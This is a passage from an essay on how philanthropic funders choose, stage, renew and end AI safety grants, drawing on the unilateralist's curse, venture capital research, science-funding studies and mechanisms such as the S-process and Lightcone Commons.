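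### When a failure costs more than the grant

Unlike a start-up investment, a safety project can do harm far greater than the loss of the money put into it, and the amount of harm may be unrelated to the size of the grant.

Some research makes AI systems both safer and more capable. A method that gets models to follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful, so it could speed up AI development. Commercial pressure can add to this risk. Coefficient notes that a badly run political campaign might set back the policy it supports. Legislators who remember an exaggerated warning may ignore the next one. Safety research can also produce dangerous information. A team that tests whether a model can help design a pathogen might find a way to make it do so and publish the method.

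Even a $50,000 grant can be enough to cause serious harm. A success elsewhere can make up for money wasted on one project, but it can't make a published method secret again. A funder can therefore sensibly accept a 90% chance that a project achieves nothing and still refuse a 2% chance that it does serious harm. Coefficient Giving looks for projects whose worst plausible outcome is acceptable. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it also said it avoided big, irrevocable decisions that it couldn't base on careful analysis.

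Small funders may be the least careful about projects that could do harm. Large funders have good reason to avoid controversial grants, since a scandal could damage all their other work. *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin* describes this as an opportunity for smaller donors, who have less to lose. That works well if the controversy would hurt only the funder, but not if the project would harm everyone, because the funders with the least to lose are the most willing to approve it.

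### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful project can go ahead if just one funder approves it. Suppose ten funders consider the same harmful proposal, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly approving it. The chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several people can each act alone and all want what is best but may misjudge it. The most optimistic person then decides for everyone. In the 1850s many people could have brought rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few could do little harm. The rabbits bred rapidly and destroyed large areas of farmland.

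The unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a project has a true value, and each person's estimate is that value plus a random error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person alone has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, even though nobody in the model is biased or selfish.

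Having more independent funders helps good but unusual projects, because one funder may support an idea that the others missed. It also makes it more likely that someone will fund a bad project. If ten funders decide independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a bad project, the chance that at least one approves it is about 65%. Shared assumptions reduce that risk, to 10% if the funders always agree, but then a good project rejected by one funder would be rejected by all of them.

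### What the remedies cost

Funders can share their information and their reasons for refusing a project, which may reveal that the one funder willing to support it has overlooked something. Sharing takes time and can make their judgements less independent. Bostrom and colleagues also note that people may still disagree after hearing all the facts, and that some information shouldn't spread.

A funder can also demand more of a project that others could have funded. If everyone else has said no, the one who says yes has probably overestimated it. In the model, if good and bad projects are equally common, the best rule for two funders is to approve a project only when their own estimate of its value is above 0.54. For four funders, the threshold rises to 1. With four funders, this rule cuts the chance that at least one of them approves a project with a true value of −1 from about 50% to 9%.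 Among good projects, it mostly excludes those that are only slightly good. The chance of approval falls from 99% to 77% for a project worth +0.5, but only from almost 100% to 94% for one worth +1.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a majority vote does nearly as well as knowing a project's true value. But the model assumes that most people will recognise a good project. The table shows what happens if each of ten funders has a 10% chance of approving a harmful project and a 40% chance of approving an unusual but valuable one.

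| Approvals needed from ten funders | Harmful project goes ahead | Valuable project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 99% |
| Two | 26% | 95% |
| Three | 7% | 83% |
| Six (a majority) | 0.01% | 17% |
| All ten | almost never | 0.01% |

Requiring a second approval removes more than half of the danger and loses only about one valuable project in 25. A majority vote removes almost all of the danger but rejects five of every six valuable projects. That is far too many for a hits-based funder, whose best grants may well be ones that most other funders would reject. Giving every funder a veto produces the opposite version of the curse, in which the most pessimistic funder decides for the whole group.

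Who gets a vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think an activity is harmful may never develop the ability to do it, so a vote among those who can do it favours the enthusiasts. Similarly, a funder who thinks a line of research is dangerous may stop looking at proposals for it. A second opinion from another funder in the same area is therefore less reassuring than one from an outside expert who doubts the whole approach.

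Bostrom and colleagues concede a historical problem for their argument: much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored everyone else. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* centres its criticism on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent thinking that a little recklessness did some good. Neither reply shows that funders today are too reckless, and whether they are probably depends on the kind of project.

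Funders therefore shouldn't ask for a second approval on every grant. If the worst likely result of a project is a report that nobody reads, the extra check takes time, screens out good ideas and prevents almost no harm. A second approval makes much more sense for the few projects that could do serious, irreversible damage, such as work on pathogens or on new ways to train more capable models. Even then, a funder can sometimes attach conditions to a grant instead of rejecting it. In 1974 American biologists paused some genetic experiments until they could discuss the dangers, and at a conference the following year they agreed on guidelines for continuing. A funder can do something similar on a small scale by paying for the research now and requiring an outside review before the team publishes.

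## When should a funder stop a project, and when give it more?

Suppose a project costs $10m and has a 5% chance of producing $100m of value. Its expected value is $5m, so a funder who pays for all of it loses $5m on average. Now suppose the first $1m pays for a prototype, and the results let the funder stop four in five such projects without stopping any that would have succeeded. The funder then spends $1m on every project and another $9m on one in five, an average of $2.8m per project started. The expected value is still $5m per project, so the funder gains $2.2m on average.

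This is staged funding, in which the funder pays in steps and decides at each step whether to stop, continue or expand. The whole improvement comes from spending an average of $7.2m less per project, since the projects themselves are no better than before. The funder can make this saving because of what it learns from spending the first $1m.

Poor information can eliminate the gain. If the funder still continues a fifth of the projects based on their prototypes, but mistakenly stops half of those that would have succeeded, it gets $2.5m of value for the same $2.8m and loses $0.3m per project started. To break even, it must continue at least 56% of the projects that would succeed.

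Venture capitalists invest in rounds because they can't predict well at the start which companies will succeed either. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) describes one large and successful American firm whose partners rated each deal when they first invested. The correlation between those ratings and the companies' eventual results was only 0.1, so the partners could barely rank the companies they backed. The ratings covered only deals that the firm had already chosen, so the partners may have been better at rejecting hopeless companies than this figure suggests.

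### When is the next payment worth making?

Once the funder has paid $1m for the prototype, it can't recover that money. It should compare only the remaining $9m with what the rest of the project is likely to produce, which makes finishing worthwhile if the chance of success is above 9%. With the unreliable prototype, projects that pass have a 12.5% chance, so the funder should finish them even though starting them was a mistake.

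A project needs a higher chance of success to justify more funding if the money has a better use. A funder who can start more projects with the reliable prototype gets about $1.80 of value for each dollar it spends. To match that, the next $9m must produce about $16m, which requires a 16% chance of success. A funder with good new proposals should therefore stop some old projects that are still worth more than they cost.

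Funders may find it hard to stop a project. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf mention investors who protect pet projects or want a reputation for being kind to founders. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that a few people make these decisions, and that their own incentives and coordination problems influence what they decide. A grantmaker who recommended a project, and has had friendly calls with its founders for a year, is badly placed to judge whether it has failed. It may help to have someone else decide on renewal, and to write down beforehand which results would justify more money.

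### Which early results are informative?

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for founders warns that nonprofits can't use revenue growth to tell whether their work is succeeding, and that even a company's revenue may not track its effect on safety. A funder therefore has to look for other signs. These are useful if they appear much more often in projects that later succeed than in projects that later fail.

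Suppose 90% of eventual successes publish a paper in their first year, but so do 70% of other projects. A paper then raises the estimated chance of success only from 5% to about 6%. Now suppose 40% of eventual successes, but only 4% of other projects, have a tool that an AI developer starts using in the first year. Most eventual successes lack this sign, but a project that shows it has about a 34% chance of success. The table applies these invented rates to the $10m example.

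| What a project must show to continue | Eventual successes that pass | Other projects that pass | Chance of success after passing | Expected gain per project started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good result from a reliable prototype | 100% | 16% | 25% | +$2.2m |
| Good result from an unreliable prototype | 50% | 18% | 12.5% | −$0.3m |
| A published paper | 90% | 70% | 6% | −$2.9m |
| Use by an AI developer | 40% | 4% | 34% | +$0.5m |

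A funder can stop most of the projects that would have succeeded and still come out ahead, provided it also stops nearly all the failures early. Stopping teams that would have succeeded is uncomfortable, but continuing to fund every team that has produced a paper costs far more.

If the three engineers who want to detect sabotage by AI agents showed that their monitor catches attacks they designed, that would be weak evidence, since they knew what to look for. Catching attacks that another team had hidden would be much more informative, and a funder could pay someone to run that test. The funder could also ask whether the monitor still works on a newer model, or how many false alarms it raises in ordinary use.

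Some signs of progress appear quickly but are only loosely related to a project's goal. Coefficient Giving recently approved an initial $10m for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that draws leading mathematicians into AI safety. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the institute aims to hire 10–30 mathematicians by January and to have 30–100 by September 2027. By January, the funder will know whether mathematicians want to join, but much less about whether their work makes AI safer, which matters more for the next grant.

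Theoretical work is the hardest to judge early, and a funder who insists on quick results may stop funding it altogether. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf similarly argue that venture capital investors prefer industries where an early test is cheap, whether or not those industries need the money most. By some accounts, the cost of a first test of an internet business fell from $5m to under $50,000 in the decade to 2015, while tests in biotechnology and clean energy stayed slow and expensive. In AI safety, a funder might learn within weeks that a monitoring tool doesn't work, but it might take years to find the flaw in a theory of why a training method is safe. A funder can judge the two kinds of work on different schedules.

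### Project Tailwind

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind*, its call for "philanthropic founders" who would build things that markets won't provide. It offers them money in three tiers.

| Tier | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2m | 9–18 months | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2m–$20m | 18–36 months | Launch and grow an organisation |
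| Scale | $20m–$200m or more | none given | Start an organisation with exceptional founders, or expand one with a strong record |

Pre-seed money is usually a research or planning grant, and the founders don't need a legal entity yet. Coefficient Giving advises them to use the time to talk to people who already do similar work. If the founders decide that an existing organisation could do the job better, they can ask for money to start a team there. A pre-seed grant can therefore be useful even if the founders never start an organisation.

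New organisations can enter the scale tier directly, much as Resolution received its $160m without a smaller grant first. The funder then relies on the founders' past work instead of results from a cheap first stage.

Teams also don't have to wait for a grant to run out before they ask for more. A team that tries a few ideas and makes progress with one can apply for seed funding within three months of receiving its pre-seed money. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, making a good team wait another 15 months would be wasteful.

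But early success is more likely to be luck, especially if a team can try several ideas and present the best one. In the $10m example, about 16% of eventual failures pass the reliable prototype test. Suppose each project could take an equally good test every three months for a year and had to pass only once. If the results were independent, about half of the eventual failures would pass. The funder would continue 52% of all its projects, and would lose $0.7m per project started instead of gaining $2.2m.

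A real team's results are related from one quarter to the next, so the damage would be smaller. Still, a funder should ask for stronger evidence from a team that applies after three months, and ask about the ideas that didn't work. It can be more confident about a group with a long record. Coefficient Giving's $68m renewal for Epoch AI, for instance, was more than double its total funding for Epoch over the previous four years.

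The published terms have no matching rule for ending a grant early, so the main chance to stop a Tailwind project is probably when the team next applies for funding. By then, the team may have spent up to $2m at pre-seed or $20m at seed.

### How much money should a funder keep for later stages?

Most of a staged budget goes on later stages. In the $10m example, the funder spends $1m on each project's first stage and an average of $1.8m on its later stages, so it should reserve about 64% of its money for them.

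The right share depends on how many projects move up and how much bigger the next grant is. Each of Tailwind's tiers is ten times as large as the one before. If one project in ten moved up each time, and grants were typical of their tier, the funder would spend equal amounts on all three tiers. If one in five moved up, pre-seed grants would get a seventh of the money, seed grants two sevenths and scale grants four sevenths.

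Luck matters too, particularly for small funders. Suppose a funder has $10m and its projects are a tenth the size of those in the example, with $100,000 for the first stage and $900,000 for the rest. If it starts 35 projects, it can afford to continue seven, the number it should expect to pass. But there is about a 40% chance that more than seven pass, and then it has to turn away at least one project that met its standard. If it starts 25 instead, it can continue eight, which will be enough about 95% of the time. On average, it will have about $3m left for later projects.

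Running out of money to continue projects is expensive. If the funder in the $10m example can continue only half of the projects that pass, and nobody else pays for the others, its expected gain falls from $2.2m to $0.6m per project started. If it can continue fewer than about 31% of them, it can expect to lose money.

A small funder can pay only for first stages and hope that a larger one will fund the rest. This works well if the larger funder agrees about which results are promising and still has money. Several of the largest AI safety funders may be exposed to the same AI shares, so a crash in those shares could leave good projects without a second grant.

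Venture capitalists call this danger financing risk. They can protect a company by giving it more money at the start, but then they can't withhold that money if the early results are bad. In the $10m example, paying everything at the start turns the gain of $2.2m back into a loss of $5m. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that this dilemma is worst for the most radical projects, which depend most on the option to stop. A grantmaker can partly avoid it by setting aside the second payment in cash and promising to release it if the team reaches an agreed result. The team then knows the money exists, though the funder can't spend it on anything else in the meantime.

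Plentiful funding seems to make investors bolder. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in another study, looked at start-ups that first received venture capital between 1984 and 2004, and found that those funded in boom years failed more often. But the ones that went public were valued more highly than similar companies funded in quieter years, and they filed more patents, which were cited more often. The same investors shifted towards newer technologies when they expected later funding to be plentiful. AI safety funders may be making similarly bold choices in 2026, and the boldest projects will suffer most if the money people expect next year doesn't come.

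### Does tolerance of failure improve research?

A team that must show results quickly may choose work that is sure to produce some. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this problem with a worker who, in each of two periods, can shirk, use a familiar method or try a new one. Suppose the familiar method works half the time. The new method has only a 40% chance of working at first, but if it works once, its chance of working again rises to 80%. A worker who tries the new method, and returns to the familiar one if it fails, can expect 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02 successes, compared with 1.00 from using the familiar method in both periods. But a worker whose renewal depends only on the first period will choose the familiar method, because its chance of success in that period is 50% rather than 40%.

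Manso concluded that an employer who wants people to try new methods should tolerate early failure, or even reward it, and pay well for later success. Someone who fails and then succeeds should earn more than someone who does the reverse. The employer must also commit to these terms in advance, and give prompt feedback so that people don't waste time on bad ideas. In the model, threatening to dismiss people could help or hurt, because it discourages both laziness and experiments.

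The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, appoints biologists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction freely. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, pays for specific projects, typically for three to five years, and is less forgiving at renewal. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in 1993–95 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who relied mainly on NIH grants. It dropped scientists who had no close match in the other group and gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI scientists.

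Azoulay and colleagues estimated that appointment by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) increased a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers among the most-cited 1% by 97%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops (papers with a lower citation rank than anything they had published before). They take this as a sign of greater risk-taking, but people who publish 39% more papers will probably have more flops anyway. Higher output is less able to explain the large increase in top papers, and the scientists also moved on to newer topics.

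HHMI was patient at first and stricter later. It ended 15.5% of appointments after the first term, when a scientist's recent achievements made little difference to the decision, and 28% of the remainder after the second, when recent achievements mattered a great deal. The benefits appeared only after four or five years, when the two groups' results began to diverge. A Tailwind pre-seed grant lasts at most 18 months. A funder who expects powerful AI before 2030 may not be able to wait as long as HHMI does.

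There are other reasons for caution. HHMI scientists had much more money and published no more papers per dollar than the NIH group. Nobody assigned scientists to the two groups at random, so HHMI's judges may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. All of these scientists already had impressive records, so the study tells us little about whether to be equally patient with a new team that has never finished a project.

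A laboratory experiment avoids the problem of selection. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013), volunteers ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager recommended a decent strategy for the business district. A stand at the school could make more money, but only with a different recipe and price. By the end, about 80% of volunteers paid a share of profits from only the last ten rounds were selling at the school, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid a share of profits from all 20 rounds.

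The fixed wage didn't punish failure either, yet it worked less well than the delayed reward. Of the people who received it, 55% kept careful track of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those with the delayed reward. Tolerating failure may not be enough on its own. However, the experiment lasted about an hour, and Ederer and Manso had designed it so that exploration would be worthwhile. It measured how people respond to a contract and doesn't show how often a new approach to AI safety is better than an old one.

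### Small first grants to energy companies

The US Department of Energy has used staged funding for decades. Small companies compete for a first grant of about $150,000, and the winners can apply nine months later for about $1m more. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compares companies that officials ranked just above the cut-off for a first grant with those ranked just below it. The two groups should be much alike, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant.

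An earlier draft, Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), found that the first grant increased a company's chance of later raising venture capital from 10% to 19%. The National Academies report in a review of the programme that it also increased the company's citation-weighted patents by at least 30%. The effects were stronger for companies that were short of money. Howell found it unlikely that winners did better just because the award impressed investors, which suggests that the work they did with the money made the difference.

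The second grant was about seven times as large, but Howell reports in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, that it had no measurable effect except a small increase in cited patents. Nearly 40% of the first-stage winners never applied for it, and a disproportionate number of these had raised venture capital. The rules seem to have kept them from applying, because a company was ineligible if it had changed its business strategy or if investors owned more than half of it.

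Second grants can still be useful, but a badly designed second stage can lose the best projects from the first. A team that learns something in its first year will often want to change its plan, and a funder who holds it to its original milestones may waste the information it paid for. Similarly, Howell found that US Air Force grants for ideas that companies proposed themselves led to more patents, venture capital and military use, while grants for narrowly specified technologies had no measurable effect.

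A successful energy company can attract private investors after a $150,000 grant, so it may not need the government's $1m. An AI safety team that publishes its research for free usually can't attract investors, and may depend on the same few funders for its second grant. For AI safety, Howell's results therefore support small first grants more clearly than they support leaving later stages to someone else.

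### Patience and the readiness to stop

The case for tolerance seems to conflict with the case for staged funding. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, argue that investors who tolerate early failure choose safer projects. An investor who has promised to continue after bad results has to make the second payment anyway, so it can afford to start only projects that are worth the cost of both payments. In the $10m example, this investor needs a project with at least a 10% chance of success from the start, while one who is ready to stop can begin with a 5% chance.

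Founders prefer a patient investor because they don't want to be out of work after a year. If investors compete for founders, they may all promise patience, and then nobody will fund the most radical projects. In 2026, Coefficient Giving reported more promising projects than people to work on them, so AI safety funders could also be tempted to promise patience. But they compete less directly than venture capitalists, and founders outside a large funder's favoured areas may have nobody else to ask.

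A funder's readiness to stop projects may drive away good founders. The funder in the $10m example spends $2.8m per project started, so its gain disappears if the threat of stopping deters so many of the best founders that the chance of success falls from 5% to 2.8%. Ederer and Manso's experiment suggests that such threats also make people explore less. In one version, people with the delayed reward knew that the game would end after ten rounds if their profits were too low. In those ten rounds they tried places other than the business district only 47% of the time, compared with 82% for those who faced no threat.

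Azoulay and colleagues studied how scientists behave after they are funded, while Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf ask which projects get funded at all, and answer mostly with a model. A patient funder could therefore get bolder work from its grantees while turning away the boldest applicants.

How readily a funder should stop a project depends on how much the first stage costs and how much the funder learns from it. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) point out that cheaper experiments make the option to stop more valuable. A funder should therefore be quick to stop a software tool that fails a clear three-month test, but slower to give up on a theorist whose first year would look much the same whether or not the idea was right. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf doubt that an investor can choose a different level of patience for each project, because founders judge investors by their general reputation. Separate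 programmes could help, with one offering long grants to people with strong records and another offering staged grants for unproven ideas.

### Ending a grant without an abrupt stop

A funder can be strict with projects and still generous to the people who work on them. An abrupt ending can leave staff without pay within weeks, and a foreign researcher's visa may depend on the job. The field can also lose out if people leave before writing up a negative result or handing over their code. Staff who fear a sudden stop may start looking for other jobs months before the decision, which makes the project look worse just when the funder is judging it.

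A tie-off grant is a final payment to a team whose grant the funder has decided not to renew. It gives people time to finish their work and look for another funder or new jobs. Similarly, when HHMI ends an appointment, it keeps paying the scientist for a generous two-year phase-down period so that they can look for other funding without closing their laboratory.

Ederer and Manso tested a small version of this idea. Some of the people who faced early termination were promised $2.50 if it happened, and they explored other locations 59% of the time in the first ten rounds, compared with 47% for those without the promise. Among people whose game didn't end early, 65% of those with the promise were selling at the school by the end, compared with 45% of those without it. When Ederer and Manso also included people whose game did end early, and looked at the choices everyone had made after ten rounds,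 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Tie-off grants are affordable if they are short. Suppose the first stage in the $10m example lasts a year, so that the team costs $1m a year. The funder stops four projects in five, so giving each stopped team six more months of pay costs an average of $0.4m per project started and reduces the funder's expected gain from $2.2m to $1.8m. Two years of pay, as at HHMI, would reduce it to $0.6m.

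The same money could fund the first stages of other projects, so a long tie-off grant is hard to justify unless it also attracts good founders. If the funder doesn't make clear that the grant is final, the team may spend the six months preparing another application. Deciding early also helps, because a decision nine months into a 12-month grant gives the team three months' notice before the tie-off grant begins.

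## Who can choose among hundreds of small projects?

Someone has to decide whether to start, renew or stop each grant, and a small grant takes nearly as much of that person's time as a large one. They must read the proposal, judge whether the idea could work, ask former colleagues about the applicants, and check that the funder can legally pay them. A reference call about three engineers takes half an hour whether they want $50,000 or $5m. The larger request raises more questions about budgets and management, but not a hundred times as many. If an assessment takes 25 hours at $100 an hour, it costs $2,500, which is 5% of the smaller grant and 0.05% of the larger one.

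### How few people do the choosing

A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving made a rough, 20-minute estimate in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30–60 full-time people investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If the field spends the $1.8 billion expected in 2026, they will direct an average of $30m–$60m each. In grants of $50,000, each person would have to approve 600–1,200 projects a year, or about three to five every working day, and also read the proposals they reject.

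80,000 Hours quotes a similar estimate from Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30m in the first year, and perhaps more than $100m. He says that if Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Both estimates come from people who want more grantmakers, but there are other signs of a shortage. A single call for proposals can bring in 500 projects. The blog post *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants, and says that some great ideas missed out because nobody could assess them in enough depth.

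Part-time evaluators are just as short of time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) has helped to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) four times. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, he reports that evaluators dealt with over 200 applications in 2026, after a filter had removed others. The fund asks evaluators for about 30 hours of work, or about nine minutes per application if they do nothing else. He has sometimes worked several times as many hours and still felt he had too little time.

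### When is another check worth making?

Suppose a grantmaker has spent five hours on a $50,000 request and likes it. Of the projects that get this far, 30% will turn out to be worthless. Another 20 hours of checking would catch half of these without rejecting any good projects. On average, the extra work saves

0.3 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $7,500

At $100 an hour, the 20-hour check costs $2,000 in pay, but when grantmakers are scarce, an hour of their time is worth far more than their pay. Someone who grants $30m in 1,800 working hours grants nearly $17,000 an hour. If that money does 10% more good now than after another year in an account, each hour is worth about $1,700, and the check costs $34,000. The funder should therefore approve the small grant without the check, accept that 30% of such projects will be worthless, and go on to the next proposal. For a $5m grant, the same check saves $750,000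 and is well worth making. On these numbers, the check breaks even at a grant of about $230,000.

Real checks also reject some good projects. If this one rejects one good project in 20, and each good project is worth $100,000 more than it costs, the funder loses another $3,500 on average (0.7 × 0.05 × $100,000), nearly half of what the check saves.

A project that could do serious harm deserves a longer check even if the grant is small. With ordinary proposals, a grantmaker can save time by looking for the worst problem early. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for the information that would most quickly make him say no.

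### How the S-process combines several judgements

SFF's S-process lets several evaluators share a budget without having to agree. The S stands for simulation, because evaluators and funders can try out many ways of delegating the money before anyone spends it (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. The curve usually falls, since a team's first $50,000 may pay for a researcher and its tenth $50,000 for a nicer office. Funders then decide how much money each evaluator will direct. They can use curves for this too, for example by giving one evaluator the first $1m and splitting the rest between two evaluators. Finally, an algorithm takes the evaluators in turn, each time giving a slice of that evaluator's money to the project where the evaluator thinks the next dollar would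 do the most good, given what the projects have already received.

Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, each allocate $100,000 in slices of $50,000. The three applicants are the engineers who want to detect sabotage by AI agents, a course for new researchers, and an opinion poll. The table shows how much each evaluator values each slice.

| Project | Ana: first, second and third slice | Ben: first, second and third slice |
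|---|---|---|
| Sabotage monitor | 10, 8, 3 | 6, 4, 2 |
| Course | 7, 5, 2 | 5, 4, 1 |
| Poll | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 3, 1 |

Ana gives her first $50,000 slice to the monitor. Ben gives his first slice to the poll, which he values at 8, compared with 5 for the course and 4 for a second slice to the monitor. Ana values a second slice for the monitor (8) slightly more than a first for the course (7), so she gives the monitor another $50,000. Ben then gives his second slice to the course (5), which he prefers to more polling (3) or a third slice for the monitor (2). The monitor ends up with $100,000, and the course and the poll with $50,000 each.

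If the fund had averaged the two sets of scores, it would have given $100,000 each to the monitor and the course, and nothing to the poll. Taking turns suits a hits-based funder better, because one enthusiast can fund a project that everyone else thinks is worthless. But the enthusiast may be wrong, and the others can't stop the grant.

If the funder trusted Ana more and gave her three of the four slices, the result would be the same, because she would pay for the course herself. Evaluators can also be tempted to game the system. An evaluator who expects others to pay for a popular project can pretend to dislike it and spend the money on a personal favourite. Mowshowitz accepts that this is possible but thinks it would be obvious to the other participants.

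The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used six evaluators in the second half of 2023 and twelve in 2025. The twelve worked in three tracks called Main, Fairness and Freedom (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). The number of good applications has grown much faster. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalls that he struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021 but had plenty by 2024. In 2025 he couldn't seriously investigate all the exciting ones, so he relied on rules of thumb. By 2026 he thought SFF's process was clearly breaking down under the load, partly because evaluators had to look at every application several times, though he still thinks well of it overall.

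### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, opened a version of the S-process to other donors. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), written by its chief executive, invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Funders can follow the platform's evaluators, bring their own, or choose projects themselves. They commit no money until they have seen where it would go.

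A funder can save many hours by delegating. Habryka suggests two or three hours for a funder who brings a trusted evaluator, about ten for one who has to decide which evaluators to trust, and about 50 for one who picks projects directly. New evaluators need at least 40–50 hours to start with and 20–30 hours in each later quarterly round. Unlike SFF's evaluators, they can ignore applications outside their own field.

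Funders who like the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one with $3m wants a project to have $100,000, and another with $1m wants it to have $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000, for a total of $75,000. Splitting costs this way reduces the temptation to wait for someone else to pay. Funders have two months to send the money after confirming their grants, and Habryka bars those who miss the deadline from future rounds.

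He expected the first round to distribute $15m–$25m. Jaan Tallinn offered $10m if other funders put in as much, Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5m, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the ARM Fund offered about $2m each. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced that it had decided the round's grants, but it will take much longer to find out whether the evaluators chose well.

The pay structure may discourage evaluators from looking for small projects. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, so a $50,000 grant earns them $1,000 in total and a $5m grant earns them $100,000. An evaluator makes far more per hour from a few large grants than from many small ones. Funders who want someone to look for small projects might do better to pay by the hour.

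Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid, because the people who know the field best usually work in it. The evaluators confirmed for the first round include two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the chief strategy officer of Epoch AI. Another, Caleb Parikh, runs both LTFF and the ARM Fund. Habryka is an evaluator too, and his staff give every application a rating of one to five stars before the evaluators read it. The platform encourages evaluators to share their reasoning with each other, which makes favouritism easier to spot. But evaluators who read each other's opinions before forming their own may all make the same mistake.

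### Regrantors and talent scouts

A regrantor can choose projects without persuading a committee. At Manifund, a donor supplies the budget, the regrantor finds a project and explains the choice in public, and the staff check that the grant is legal and send the money. This suits small grants because the regrantor often knows the applicants already and can skip much of the assessment.

Lightcone Commons has a similar scheme for teams that can't wait for the next round. Suppose a regrantor gives such a team $10,000. If the evaluators later recommend $40,000 for the project, $10,000 of that goes back into the regrantor's budget and the team gets the other $30,000. If they recommend nothing, the regrantor has $10,000 less to give away, though funders may refund part of it if the project nearly qualified. Regrantors with good judgement keep their budgets, and the others run out of money. However,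 this rewards regrantors for guessing what the evaluators will like, so it may discourage them from funding the unusual projects they are best placed to find.

Mowshowitz advises donors to give where they have local knowledge, since other funders have probably already taken the best of the obvious opportunities. 80,000 Hours calls this problem adverse selection, meaning that the proposals still looking for money may be ones that others turned down for good reason. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and each funder independently rejects 30% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. A proposal that three funders have rejected then has only a 5% chance of being good. If no other funder has seen it, the chance is still 50%. Knowing why a project has no money yet is therefore very useful, and a regrantor who knows the team may be the only person with that information.

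Regrantors' main weakness is that they fund people they know. They may have the best information about these people, but the practice excludes capable strangers and makes it easy to judge friends too kindly. Regrantors from the same training programme may also have learned to overlook the same things.

Talent scouts look for people who haven't applied. 80,000 Hours describes a grantmaker who travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run an AI safety organisation, and succeeded. In another case, Coefficient Giving provided seed funding to two researchers leaving a major AI laboratory. Both had other offers, and Coefficient Giving's Catherine Brewer thinks a slower reply would probably have lost them. But a foreign trip takes much more time than reading a proposal, so it makes little sense for a $50,000 grant. Scouts can also be charmed by confident people,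 or favour those who resemble founders they have already backed.

### Pooled funds

In a pooled fund, one team chooses projects for all the donors. About 2,000 people give through Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. If each of them spent ten hours comparing projects, the work would take about 11 years of full-time labor, mostly on the same questions.

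The Alignment Project is also a pooled fund. UK AISI received more than 800 applications for its first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60. If a reviewer needs one hour for a short application and ten for a full proposal, reviewing in two stages would take about 1,800 hours, compared with 8,000 if everyone submitted a full proposal. The saving is worthwhile only if reviewers can safely reject seven in eight applicants from a short application.

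A pooled fund's weakness is that adding donors doesn't add independent judgement, because the same team chooses for all of them. If that team overlooks a promising kind of research, none of the 2,000 donors' contributions to the fund will support it.

### How well do reviewers choose?

The best evidence comes from medical research, where public funders have kept records for decades. Reviewers often disagree. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Different reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. However, all 25 eventually won funding, so the sample contained no hopeless applications, which reviewers would probably agree on most easily.

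Nicholas Graves and colleagues (2011) studied 2,705 applications to Australia's main medical research funder. They used the differences between panel members' scores to estimate how much luck affected the results. About 9% of the applications would always have won funding and 61% never would have. For the other 29%, funding depended on chance.

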